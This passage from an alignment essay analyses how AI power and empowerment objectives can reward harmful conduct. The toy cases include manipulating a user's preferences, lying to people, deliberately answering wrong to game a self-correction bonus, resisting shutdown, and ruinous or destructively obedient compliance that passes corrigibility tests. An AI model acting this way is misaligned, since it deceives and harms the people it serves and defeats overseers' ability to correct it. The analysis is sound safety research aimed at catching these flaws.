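They see this as an advantage, because people can learn how a reliable robot responds and then use their own movements as commands. They have a point, since a wheelchair that turns when its user tilts their head slightly also amplifies a small detail of behavior, and it may give that user far more freedom. Capacity is the same in both cases, even though the wheelchair user knows the code and wants the result, while Alice knows nothing about the tables. Counting only deliberate actions helps somewhat, but even a deliberate order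 has accidental features, such as its exact timing and wording, that an assistant could use in the same way.

### Longer menus and more random choices

Capacity also rises with each item added to a menu, provided that each one leads to a different outcome. A menu of 1,000 dishes has a capacity of about 10 bits, and a menu of a million has about 20. Nobody could read the longer menu, but the formula assumes that Alice can pick out any item without effort or error. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a robot that maximizes capacity to offer people as many options as possible.

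Effective empowerment is less vulnerable to this, because options that Alice never uses do not show up in her behavior. But using her actual behavior creates a different opening. Mutual information is symmetric, so

I(action; later state) = H(action) − H(action | later state)

The last term cannot be negative, so the score at each step cannot exceed the entropy of Alice's action in that situation. If she orders soup 90% of the time and curry 10% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits, even with a perfect kitchen. If she orders each half the time, the limit is one bit. If she knows what she wants and always orders soup, it is zero. An assistant could therefore raise the limit by making her less decided, for example by withholding information that would settle the question or by giving her contradictory advice. Capacity is one bit in all three cases, so maximizing it gives the assistant no such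 incentive.

During training, the assistant's reward at each step is an estimate of the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the later state given Alice's action, divided by its probability when her action is unknown. When Alice orders her usual soup and gets it, the ratio is 1/0.9 and the reward is 0.15 bits. When she orders curry and gets it, the ratio is 1/0.1 and the reward is 3.3 bits. The assistant therefore earns about 22 times as much when she does something unusual.

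A higher ceiling does not guarantee a higher score, since Alice's actions must also affect what happens. The trick also fails under the theorem's assumptions. Reward is bounded there, so effective empowerment must approach zero as β does, and a person who acts at random scores almost nothing. But this result holds only when the score covers a very long horizon. The standard training runs in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used a γ of 0.9, which gives a much shorter one. Over a few steps, a random choice between two working buttons still provides a full bit of information about the future.

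### Counting goals and mistakes

The obvious reply is to measure whether people can get what they want, allowing for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's individual score does this by summing a person's chances of attaining each possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate this score to capacity through *goal revelation*, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. A high enough individual score guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and goal revelation can never exceed capacity.

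These relations hold in only one direction. Suppose the queen's servants always bring cake when she orders pizza, broccoli when she orders cake, and pizza when she orders broccoli. As long as she keeps ordering what she wants, her dinner reveals her wish perfectly. Goal revelation and capacity are both at their maximum of 1.58 bits, yet she never gets the food she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment can give positive guarantees. In their simulations of randomly generated one-step situations, the measures were somewhat correlated, but they agreed on the best situation only about as often as a coin flip would.

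Human error enters most clearly in the formula for the best menu size, which Heitzig and Potham call Proposition 7. To derive it, suppose a menu has k items, each of which satisfies a different goal. The item that the person wants has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0. Someone who favors better options with strength β then picks the right item with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

There are k goals, each attainable with this probability, so the individual score is

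I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

The first term grows with the menu, while the second falls as mistakes become more common. The parameter ζ sets how much reliability counts. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which rearranges to the formula k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). If β is 3 and ζ is 2, k is about 19.1, or roughly 19 items. The table shows the results for menu sizes on either side of this number.

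| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Capacity (bits) | Individual score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.3 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.0 | −1.36 |

The score stops menus from growing without limit, but the best menu is still long. At β = 3 it has 19 items, and the person picks the wrong one almost half the time. For anyone who chooses reasonably well, whatever their exact β, the chance of success at the best menu size is about (ζ − 1)/ζ, so the recommended ζ = 2 leaves it near one half. A designer who wants people to succeed 90% of the time would need a ζ of about 10, which cuts the menu to two items when β is 3.

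The result also depends heavily on the AI's estimate of β. If the AI believes β is 4 when it is really 3, it will offer about 54 items, and the person will pick the right one only 27% of the time. Heitzig and Potham also allow β to vary with the situation, which gives the AI a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well. For example, an assistant might wait until Alice is rested before asking her to decide something.

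Making Alice's choices more random no longer raises the score. The formula uses how she would act if she had each goal, so how often she actually wants soup doesn't affect the score. With two dishes and ζ = 2, choosing at random would lower her score from 1 bit to −1 bit.

Amplified details are harder to exclude. If Alice doesn't know how her handling of the menu affects who gets a table, she can't use that effect to pursue any goal. When the assistant's model correctly predicts that she doesn't know, the score gives the assistant no credit for the effect. The score may even fall, because an effect she can't foresee can get in the way of what she is trying to do. But it could still rise if the assistant teaches her the code, or if the assistant's model wrongly assumes that she knows it.

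Trivial distinctions still inflate the score whenever they appear in the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a perfectly rational person in a one-step choice, with every final state as a goal and ζ set to 1, the individual score is at least as high as capacity. Since each color of the lamp is certain to appear when chosen, a higher ζ makes no difference, and the panel gets its full 10 bits. Allowing for human error shrinks the panel's advantage but doesn't remove it. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the assistant would cut the panel from 1,024 colors to about 19, for a score of 2.40 bits, compared with 0.86 for a choice between two treatments.

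## Checking whether the score pays for changing what the principal wants

The dinner assistant could raise its score by giving Alice stronger tastes. With longer formulas, the incentive is harder to see, and it may favor a different change. A designer can find it by holding the AI's obedience constant and varying only what the principal wants:

1. Fix how the world responds to each of the principal's actions.
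2. Fix how reliably the principal acts on whatever values they have.
3. Change the values, or the probabilities of different values, and compute the score again.
4. If the score changes, note which values raise it, and ask whether the AI could push the principal toward them.

Because the service is the same, any change in the score at step 3 comes only from the change in what the principal wants. Unlike the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues, this calculation also shows which changes in values the objective rewards, and how strongly.

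### An obedient AI and two dishes

Suppose a kitchen makes two dishes, A and B. Alice rates the dish she prefers 1 and the other 0, and she always orders the one she prefers. The AI always brings what she orders. Its world model assigns probability p to her preferring A. The *actual distribution*, P, is the model's probability distribution over the values the principal really has.

Harms's formula compares acting on one set of values, v, with acting on another, v′. Suppose that a designer draws both from P. The first average is 1, because Alice always gets the dish she prefers. The baseline term is the chance that v and v′ favor the same dish, which is p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting gives

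power = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The score is 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, although in both cases Alice orders what she wants every evening and gets it. The AI can almost triple its score by turning her firm preference into an even split between A and B, for example by praising A one day and B the next.

The baseline term causes this. If Alice almost certainly prefers A, a second preference drawn from P will almost certainly be for A too, so acting on it would get her the same dish. When she prefers A, her local power is therefore only 1 − p, or 0.1 at p = 0.9.

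With more dishes, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Ten equally likely favorites give 0.9, so the AI can also raise the score by spreading her interest over more dishes.

This incentive can be stronger than the incentive to serve Alice well. If the AI brings the right dish with probability q and the wrong one otherwise, the score is

power = (2q − 1) · 2p(1 − p)

At q = 0.75 and p = 0.9, the score is 0.09. Perfect service would raise it to 0.18, but making her equally likely to want either option would raise it to 0.25 with no improvement in service. When p is 0.9, changing her preference in this way raises the score more than perfecting the service does whenever the AI already gets more than 68% of orders right.

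Harms draws v′ from a fixed reference distribution instead of P because, in the usual case where power is positive, an AI scored with P gains by making the principal's values more random. Harms calls designing such an AI a really bad idea. If v′ were drawn from a P that puts all its weight on one set of values, v′ would always equal v, and power would be zero however obedient the AI is. Harms compares this to fatalism, because the formula would no longer represent Alice's choices as caused by her values.

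### When power is negative

Harms also describes the reverse case, in which spiteful servants always bring the dish that Alice did not order. Then q is 0, and the score is −2p(1 − p). It is −0.5 if she is equally likely to prefer either dish, −0.18 if she prefers A with probability 0.9, and 0 if she is certain to prefer A.

An AI that could not stop the servants would therefore score higher by making her always want the same dish. Any dish would do, and she would still get the wrong one every evening. A designer who runs the check only with servants who cooperate would miss this incentive, so the check is worth repeating with servants who work against her.

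At q = 0.5, her order has no effect on what arrives, and the score is zero for every p. An AI in that kitchen gains nothing by changing her values until it has made the kitchen respond to her orders.

### Indecision and ignorance

An AI can also influence Alice's values by stopping a change that would have happened anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a definition that covers this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Under that definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person's values if every policy that maximizes it makes those values develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. Suppose Alice is undecided today but would settle on A by herself within a month. The score 2p(1 − p) is highest if she never settles, so the best policy keeps her undecided. The AI might do this just by raising an old doubt whenever she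 is about to make up her mind.

The score also depends on whose uncertainty p describes. Harms's formula conditions on the environment, so p measures how far Alice's circumstances leave her values open. A designer might instead compute p from the AI's current beliefs about her. The AI would then score higher by staying ignorant. If it started at p = 0.5 and asked her a question that would move its estimate to either 0.9 or 0.1, the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.18 whatever she answered. Because 2p(1 − p) curves downward, evidence about her preference can never raise the expected score. An assistant with this objective would have a reason not to ask Alice about her preferences, even if it never tried to change them.

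### Making people easier to satisfy

A better-known worry is that an AI will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that a machine could do this gradually, through subtle changes to a person's surroundings, and compares it to how culture and propaganda lead people to comply with existing power structures. He raises this as an open problem for his own proposal, in which machines pursue human preferences they are uncertain about and learn from behavior.

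Carroll and colleagues work through a case in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 by his original values, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, converting him yields a net gain from the third step. If it rates every step by the values he ends up with, converting him yields a net gain after a single step. They compare the first objective to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time, and the second to the usual way of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers.

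They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of values and a one-way change between them. If the best possible long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, and the system plans far enough ahead, then every optimal policy makes the change. The theorem covers objectives that add up current ratings, and it doesn't assume that the new values are worse or that the person would object to them.

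This incentive differs from the one in 2p(1 − p), and the two can favor opposite changes. Suppose the kitchen can always make A but manages to make B only half the time, and serves A when B fails. Alice's expected satisfaction is then p + (1 − p)/2, while her power averaged over P is p(1 − p).

| Chance that Alice prefers A | Expected satisfaction | Power averaged over P |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
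| 90% | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

An AI that maximizes satisfaction would make Alice certain to want A, while one that maximizes power averaged over P would make her undecided. A designer who tests only for the first change could see Alice's tastes become less settled and conclude that nothing is wrong.

### Influence scores that share this incentive

Some influence scores do reward making people easier to satisfy, at least in part. Local power does so when it is calculated with Alice's own ratings, even if the comparison values v′ come from a fixed list. Suppose the kitchen always gets pizza orders right but mixes up cake and broccoli orders half the time. Alice always orders her favorite food, which she rates 1, and she rates the others 0. If the list gives each food an equal chance of being the favorite, her local power is 0.67 when she loves pizza and 0.17 when she loves cake.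 The AI can therefore raise its score by turning a cake lover into a pizza lover.

However, giving Alice preferences that are easier to satisfy raises her local power only if she comes to want things that her orders control. If the kitchen serves pizza every evening regardless of her order, making her love pizza would raise her satisfaction to the maximum, but her local power would stay at zero.

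It also gains if she wants them more intensely. Queen Alice rated pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and had a local power of 56.7 with fully obedient servants. If an AI changes her ratings to 100, −100 and −100, her local power doubles to 113.3. The dinner assistant had the same incentive to sharpen tastes.

In its standard form, Heitzig and Potham's individual score doesn't reward changing what Alice wants, because it counts every possible goal whether or not she has it. In the kitchen where B succeeds half the time, her score with ζ = 2 is log₂(1 + 0.25), or 0.32 bits, for every value of p.

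Heitzig and Potham mention a variant that learns the weights from a person's behavior, but it does not avoid this incentive. It replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. In the same kitchen, the score is then log₂(p + 0.25(1 − p)), where p is the weight on the dish that the kitchen can reliably provide. The score rises from −0.68 bits at p = 0.5 to −0.11 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 1. If later scores use the weights that the AI has learned by then, the AI gains by making Alice want that dish, and it gains sooner if the weights follow her behavior faster.

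### Forcing the order

An AI might control what Alice orders without changing her values. An objective that counted the share of orders carried out would reward this, since the AI could make her always ask for something easy, such as pizza. Harms's formula does not reward it, because a forced order is the same in both terms, so the terms cancel and the score is zero.

Partial pressure lowers the score in proportion. Suppose the AI makes Alice order A with probability f whatever she wants, and otherwise lets her order freely. With a fully obedient kitchen, the two-dish score becomes

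power = 2p(1 − p)(1 − f)

Pressure that works half the time therefore halves the score. This protection holds whether the values come from the actual distribution or from a fixed one, because the factor (1 − f) appears in both cases.

But it does not extend to Alice's values. Suppose the AI persuades her to love pizza, and she then orders it freely. Her order still follows from what she wants, since she would have ordered cake if she had wanted cake. With a fixed distribution, her power is unchanged, so the AI has secured the easy order without lowering its score. A designer therefore has to check for pressure on actions and on values separately, because a formula can penalize pressure on actions and ignore pressure on values.

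### Changing how people pursue goals

The individual score ignores other people's actual goals as well as Alice's. The AI works out her chances by averaging over all the goals that the people around her might have, so it gains nothing by making her neighbor Ben want to help her.

But the score depends on how people act once they have a goal, and step 2 of the check held that behavior constant. When a designer lets it vary too, the AI has other ways to gain from changing people.

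Heitzig and Potham noted in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) that one way to raise the score is to bring about situations in which a person favors better options more strongly, which means a higher β. With two dishes, raising β from 1 to 3 increases Alice's individual score from 0.10 to 0.86 bits, although the kitchen and the menu stay the same.

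An AI could get this gain by teaching Alice or letting her rest, which most people would welcome. But it could also get it by making her more single-minded. In the model, she pursues one goal at a time, so hesitating because she cares about two things counts as error. Suppose she wants a promotion but sometimes leaves work early to see her children. Leaving early is a mistake relative to the goal of promotion, so an AI that talked her out of her doubts would raise β. Her list of possible goals would be the same, but many people would say that the AI had changed her values.

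Harms's formula can also reward changing what the principal wants, even when the distribution of values is fixed. The queen orders her favorite food 90% of the time, which gives her a power of 42.7 with obedient servants. If an AI trained her to order it every time, her power would be 50.2.

The AI could also raise the score by changing people's habits. In the 2025 version of the score, a person acts sometimes from habit and otherwise deliberately, and the habits include social norms. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to follow norms that help people attain their goals. By the same reasoning, it has a motive to instill such norms where people lack them, or to weaken norms that get in the way. Teaching everyone to pass on the right in a corridor seems harmless, but teaching people never to object to their neighbors' plans could also raise the score if the neighbors gained more than the objectors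 lost.

### False beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave. It would do so where correct beliefs would leave people less able to attain their goals. They expect this in situations where correctly anticipating each other's behavior leads people to a bad result for everyone. They present this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, but a small example shows how it could work.

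Suppose Alice and Ben share a path that either can clear of snow. Each knows that the other usually does it, so on some mornings neither does, and both are stuck at home. If the AI tells each that the other is away, both come out to shovel and the path is always clear. Each can then reach more places, so the lie raises both individual scores, as long as the extra shoveling doesn't keep them from achieving other goals.

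A lie can also become true because people believe it. Suppose Alice and Ben can repair a footbridge only if both turn up, and each stays home because they expect the other to. Without the bridge, each can reliably reach two places, which is one bit. With it, each can reach four, or two bits. If ξ is 1, their combined score is 0 bits without the bridge and 1 bit with it. An AI could raise the score by that bit if it falsely told each of them that the other had promised to come. It might gain as much by honestly saying "Ben will come if you do", but the score doesn't favor the honest method when both work.

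Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI serving a single, perfectly rational person scores best by openly committing to what it was going to do anyway, because someone who knows how the AI will respond can plan better. With several people, this argument doesn't cover what the AI tells them about each other, because accurate information can change everyone's behavior at once and leave them all worse off.

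As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the AI's own model predicts. This would also give the AI a reason to share its predictions. The penalty would apply in the snowy path case, where Alice thinks Ben is away while the AI expects him to shovel. It would probably miss the lie in the bridge case, because by the time Alice and Ben set out, each expects the other to come and the AI predicts the same. To catch this lie, the penalty would also have to cover what the AI told them.

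Heitzig and Potham also doubt that such manipulation is necessarily undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power overall. But the AI would use its own score to decide when power has increased, and the score leaves out whether people would accept being deceived. Alice and Ben might rather have their path blocked occasionally than have an assistant that lies to them.

### What each score rewards

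The table covers the scores discussed so far, including the information-based ones. "No direct reward" means that changing the principal's values doesn't in itself raise the score. None of these scores directly penalizes such a change, so an AI might still make it as a side effect of something else that raises the score.

| Score | Change in the principal that raises it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction, by the values held at the time | Wanting what is easy to provide or will happen anyway |
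| Power averaged over the actual distribution, when positive | More random values |
| Power averaged over the actual distribution, when negative | Values concentrated on one point |
| Local power by the principal's own ratings | Stronger wants, especially for things that their orders control |
| Power averaged over a fixed distribution | No direct reward for new values; acting more reliably on any values |
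| Channel capacity | No direct reward for new values, which do not enter the formula |
| Effective empowerment | Less predictable choices, if they still affect what happens |
| Individual score, all goals counted equally | No direct reward for new goals; more effective pursuit of any goal, and false beliefs about others where these help |
| Individual score, weighted by likely goals | Wanting what the person can already attain, plus the changes in the row above |

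## Checking whether the score pays for making outcomes hinge on arbitrary choices

The dinner assistant's score was the gap between the best and worst orders Alice could place. It could widen that gap by changing her tastes or by adding a plate of spoiled fish to the menu. If she rates the fish 0 and her favorite dish 52, the gap grows from 4 points to 52. She never orders the fish, and her dinners are no better than before, but ordering the wrong dish by mistake could now leave her much worse off.

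Many influence scores compare what follows from one choice with what follows from another, and an AI can widen the difference from either end. To find out whether a score rewards widening it from the bottom, a designer can take these steps:

1. Fix what happens when the principal chooses as they normally would.
2. Make the result of some other choice worse, and compute the score again.
3. If the score rises, check whether the AI's policy can affect that result.
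4. If it can, work out whether real people would ever experience the worse result.

The last step matters because a case that looks hypothetical in the formula may be the normal case in real life.

### Withholding help until someone asks

Suppose an assistant can lock Alice's front door at night. She rates a night with the door locked 10 and a night with it unlocked 0. The designer wants her requests to make a difference, so the score is the value of a night when she asks minus the value of a night when she doesn't.

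An assistant that locks the door every night scores 10 − 10 = 0, because asking changes nothing. One that waits for her request scores 10 − 0 = 10. One that props the door open whenever she forgets to ask, which she would rate −20, scores 10 − (−20) = 30. If she remembers nine nights out of ten, her average night is worth 10 with the first assistant, 9 with the second, and 7 with the third. The score therefore ranks the three policies in the reverse order of their average value to her. A test of obedience would not reveal this, since all three assistants do everything she asks.

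Harms first defined power by comparing Alice's action with doing nothing, and that definition has the same flaw. An AI could raise the score by making it terrible for her to do nothing.

One remedy is to subtract something that the AI's policy can't change, such as the value of a night in a house with no assistant. The AI then has no reason to prop the door open. But the score still leaves out what happens on the nights when she forgets, so the AI has no reason to keep the door shut either unless the designer counts those nights too.

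Some language models already train on a difference of this kind. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method called SCoRe, in which a model answers a question, looks for errors and answers again. The second attempt earns a bonus of

α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is there to stop the model from settling into giving its best answer first and never correcting anything. It also imposes a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

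But the model can also increase the difference by lowering r₁. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, ran SCoRe with α set to 10 and a reward of 1 for each correct attempt. A model that is right both times gets 2 points in total, while one that is wrong first and right second gets 11. A model that knows the answer could therefore gain 9 points by deliberately answering wrong the first time.

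The same danger arises in Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, which trains a model to answer, argue against its answer and then decide who was right. Rewarding corrections gives the model a reason to spoil its first answer, and they report observing this exploit in their codebase. Their final reward gives 1 point for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct final answer, or 2 for the final answer if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Leaving aside a smaller reward for judging the objection correctly, a model that makes a deliberate mistake can at best score the same as one that answers correctly both times. With this reward, the accuracy of first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.6% on one model and from 27.0% to 36.9% on another.

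First answers also improved in their SCoRe runs, to 55.3% and 32.9%, even though making them worse could have gained 9 points. On the second model, the improvement was smaller than with the other training methods, which all reached about 37%. The bonus may not be the reason, because SCoRe keeps first answers close to the original model's for the first half of training, and its results varied widely between runs. The reward contained the incentive, but these runs show little sign that the models learned to act on it.

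### Ruin as the best policy

Harms's power formula also subtracts a baseline. It rates outcomes by one set of values, v, and subtracts the rating, also by v, of the outcomes that would have followed if the principal had acted on other values, v′. Late in 2025, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request, Harms discovered that an AI could score very well by making this baseline worse.

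Two simplifications make the flaw easy to see. The first is that an order reveals exactly which values lie behind it. The second is that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. Its policy is then a function f with two inputs, the principal's true values and the values revealed by the order, and the formula becomes

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ both come from the fixed reference distribution Q. In the first average, someone whose true values are v′ gives the order that someone with values v would give. In the baseline term, the order matches the person's true values.

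Harms had expected this formula to produce obedience. In the first average, the AI learns from the order exactly which values will be used to rate the outcome, so it should follow the order. In the baseline term, the AI knows v′ but not v, so it can't single out v for harm. If the AI ignored orders so as to lower the baseline, it would also risk lowering the first average.

The mistake was overlooking that the AI can tell the two averages apart. The order and the true values always agree in the baseline average but often disagree in the first. An AI can therefore compare these two inputs, obey when they differ, and do as much damage as possible when they match.

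Suppose half the possible principals want outcome A and half want outcome B. Each principal rates the outcome it wants at 1, the other at 0, and a ruined world at −10. If the AI obeys every order, the first average is 1. The baseline term is 0.5, because acting on random values produces the right outcome half the time. Power is therefore 0.5.

Now suppose the AI ruins the world whenever the order matches the true values, and obeys otherwise. When v and v′ are the same, both terms are −10 and cancel. When v and v′ differ, the first term is 1 and the baseline is −10, for a difference of 11. Each case arises half the time, so power is 5.5, eleven times what it is when the AI always obeys.

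| Policy | First average | Baseline term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruin the world when order and true values match, obey otherwise | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The ruin lowers the AI's score by 5.5 points through the first average but raises it by 10.5 points through the baseline. No policy can score higher, because cases with matching values always cancel and no difference can exceed 11, the distance from the best outcome to the worst.

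The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the ruined world is worth −R to everyone, this policy scores (1 + R)/2, so it beats obedience whenever the AI can cause an outcome worse than the one a person didn't want. Harms gives all value functions the same range, which limits R but doesn't remove the incentive.

The AI also doesn't need to know the true values perfectly. Suppose it guesses them from faces or past behavior and is right with probability s. A policy of ruining the world whenever the guess matches the order then scores (21s − 10)/2. At s = 0.6 the score is 1.3, more than twice the score for obedience, and the policy scores higher than obedience whenever s is above about 0.52.

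### Why real principals would meet the ruin

In practice, the AI ruins the world in the main case and obeys only in the imaginary comparison, although the formula makes it look the other way around. Alice wants A, so she orders A. Her order matches her values, and the AI ruins the world. It would obey her only if she ordered B by mistake, because then her order wouldn't match her values, and she would get B, which she doesn't want.

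This also invalidates Harms's earlier argument about shutdown, in which the AI waits for the principal to express a wish and then carries it out. If the principal wants the AI to shut down and says so, the order matches the principal's values, and the AI has reason to cause the worst outcome it can instead of shutting down.

Harms points out that an easy way for the AI to cause ruin is to make itself incorrigible and then turn as much of the universe as it can into garbage. Harms warns that it might also torture people and any aliens it could reach, because it would look for outcomes that are very bad according to most values in Q. Harms's penalty for changing the principal's values would not prevent this, because the AI can ruin the world without first changing anyone's values.

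### Obedience that is worst by other values

Hiding the principal's true values from the AI, so that it sees only orders, would remove the comparison the ruin depends on, but the AI could reach the same score in another way.

Suppose the AI always carries out the order, but in the way that is worst for everyone who would have ordered something else. When Alice asks for A, she gets an outcome that is worth 1 to people who want A and −10, instead of 0, to people who want B. Orders for B work the same way, with the values swapped. The first average is still 1, because everyone gets what they ordered. The baseline term is the average of 1 and −10, or −4.5. Power is therefore 1 − (−4.5) = 5.5, the same as in the ruin case.

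In the essay that introduced the formula, Harms had already noted that an AI could increase empowerment by making worlds that suit one set of values as bad as possible by the standards of other sets. Harms added that the baseline term probably needs more thought.

This kind of obedience would be harder to detect than ruin. Alice wanted A and received it, so she is no worse off by the values in the model. The obedience harms other people, and it harms Alice if she ordered A by mistake or later comes to prefer B. A real person's values are also broader than a preference for A over B. Someone who chooses a concert over an evening in the park may still be upset that the assistant had the park paved over.

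An AI that maximizes channel capacity can raise its score by attaching enormous consequences to small decisions, such as how Alice puts down a menu. The score doesn't depend on whether those consequences are good or bad. Under Harms's formula, the AI gains specifically by making the consequences bad for someone.

### Dropping the subtraction

Harms considered two patches. The simpler one drops the baseline term:

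power′ = E[v(f(v′, v))]

In the two-outcome example, obedience now scores 1 and ruin scores −4.5, so the AI prefers to obey. Destructive obedience also scores 1, but ordinary obedience scores higher than it if people sometimes order the wrong thing. If 5% of orders are mistakes, ordinary obedience scores 0.95 and destructive obedience scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45.

But the baseline term was also useful. If the AI ignores orders altogether, the two terms of the original formula cancel and it scores zero. Without the subtraction, the AI gets credit for giving people what most of them would want anyway. Harms worries that it would then act on typical or simple values whenever an order is unclear.

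Suppose 80% of the weight in Q is on wanting A, and people order what they want 75% of the time. Under the patched formula, obeying every order scores 0.75 and bringing A every time scores 0.8, so the AI would bring A even when someone plainly asks for B, because the request is probably a mistake. Under the original formula, obeying every order scores 0.16 and always bringing A scores 0.

The AI would still have a reason to help people express themselves, since perfectly reliable orders would raise its score to 1. But it might do something drastic in the meantime. In Harms's example, an order is ambiguous and gathering power would serve most of the values in Q. The AI might gather the power first and resolve the ambiguity later.

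The formula has a further weakness when there are more than two kinds of principal. It draws true values and orders independently, so with 100 equally likely kinds, they match in only 1% of the cases it averages. In real life they nearly always match. An AI that ruins the world whenever they match scores 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, not far below the obedient AI's score of 1. With 1,000 kinds, the gap is about 0.01. As the list covers more of the values people might have, the score depends less on what happens to people who order what they want, and a small error in the AI's estimates could more easily make ruining the world score higher than obedience.

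The draws are independent so that servants who read the queen's face and ignore her orders get no credit for obedience. Replacing v′ with v would put all the weight on the realistic case, but these servants would then score as well as those who obey.

### Adding another layer of counterfactuals

The second patch keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, v*, from Q:

power* = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v*, v′))]

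In the original baseline term, the order always matched the true values, which is how the AI could recognize it. Now the order reflects v′ while the true values are v*, so the order matches the true values equally often in both terms. Harms believes this stops the AI from gaining anything by knowing the true values.

Obedience scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as before. The policy that ruins the world when order and values match has a first average of −4.5. In its second average, half the cases match and are worth −10, and the other half are worth 0.5 on average, which makes −4.75. Its score is −4.5 − (−4.75) = 0.25, so obedience scores higher.

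However, obedience outscores ruin by the same amount no matter how terrible the ruined world is. Ruin occurs equally often in both terms, so its value cancels out, and the score would still be 0.25 if everyone rated the ruined world −1,000,000. The AI loses only the credit for the orders it didn't carry out. With 100 kinds of principal, obedience scores 0.99 and ruin scores 0.98.

The extra layer makes no difference to an AI that ignores true values and looks only at orders, so destructive obedience still scores 5.5.

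| Formula | Ordinary obedience | Ruin when order and values match | Destructive obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Without the subtraction | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| With the extra layer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |

Harms objects that the second patch complicates the formula, keeps the minus sign and no longer expresses the idea of power cleanly. Telling the AI to assume that it can't detect the principal's true values might seem simpler, but a policy chosen under that assumption could do anything in the real world if the AI can in fact detect them. The AI would have to learn to ignore what it knows about the principal's values rather than assume it knows nothing.

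### Harms's verdict and the replies

Harms recommends neither patch and concludes that the formula should be discarded, except as a cautionary tale. Harms advises extreme care when subtracting any term meant to reflect a person's values, even hypothetical ones. Harms also draws a lesson about checking from the fact that none of the researchers who read the work seem to have spotted the problem, though few had examined the mathematics closely and no colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had vetted it seriously.

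One reader proposed turning this failure into an exercise in which people see the formula and the reasons for hope, learn that it is dangerously broken, and look for the flaw themselves. Others were more optimistic about repairs, and one suggested dropping the subtraction and replacing Q with a learned estimate of the fairly short-term goals people tend to have. This would help with unclear orders, because the AI would fall back on something closer to what people really want. But if the estimate keeps updating as Alice changes, the AI can again gain by making her want whatever is easiest to provide.

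Another reader suggested subtracting only half of the comparison term, expecting this to prevent ruin but not to stop the AI from accumulating resources for the user. In Harms's formula, this change does prevent ruin in the example with two kinds of principal, where obedience scores 0.75 and ruin scores 0.5. With three equally likely kinds, however, obedience scores 0.83 and ruin scores 2.33. Destructive obedience beats ordinary obedience even with two kinds, by 3.25 to 0.75. Halving the term reduces how much the AI gains by lowering it, but the AI can still come out ahead wherever it can do enough damage.

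Formulas could have mattered in this case, although a third reader doubted that they matter much given how developers train AI today. Months before Harms found the flaw, Potham and Harms had proposed training agents on a formal measure of corrigibility and using the results to train language models. An agent that learned to cause ruin would probably have been detected early, because a simulated principal who asked for what they wanted would not have received it. An agent that obeyed destructively could have gone undetected for longer. The plan's core tests cover compliance with shutdown, responsiveness to new goals, transparency and the handling of ambiguous instructions, and an AI could pass all of them while carrying out each order in the way that does the most damage to everything else.

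### Scores without a baseline

A score that subtracts nothing can still reward an AI for adding a terrible option. Suppose two buttons in Alice's house both turn on the same lamp. The AI rewires one to delete all her photographs instead. Channel capacity rises from zero to one bit, because her choice of button now affects the outcome. It would not rise further if the AI made the deletion worse.

Heitzig and Potham's individual score has no comparison case for the AI to lower, but "the photographs are gone" counts as a goal because it is a possible state of the world. If only the lamp and the photographs are at stake and Alice always presses the button she intends, her score also rises from zero to one bit. If she picks the right button 95% of the time and ζ is 2, it rises to 0.85 bits. In a fuller model, her occasional mistakes count against the rewiring, because losing the photographs would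 make other goals unreachable later.

The rewired button is much less dangerous than the flaw in Harms's formula. Alice loses her photographs only if she presses it, and she can learn not to. The AI has no reason to make her press it, whereas an AI that maximizes Harms's formula brings about the worst outcome precisely when she asks for what she wants.

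## Checking whether the score pays for dependence on the AI

An assistant can either teach Alice to cook or cook for her. If it teaches her, she can have any of 16 dishes (4 bits) with its help and any of 8 (3 bits) without it. If it cooks for her, she can have any of 32 dishes (5 bits) with its help but only 2 (1 bit) without it.

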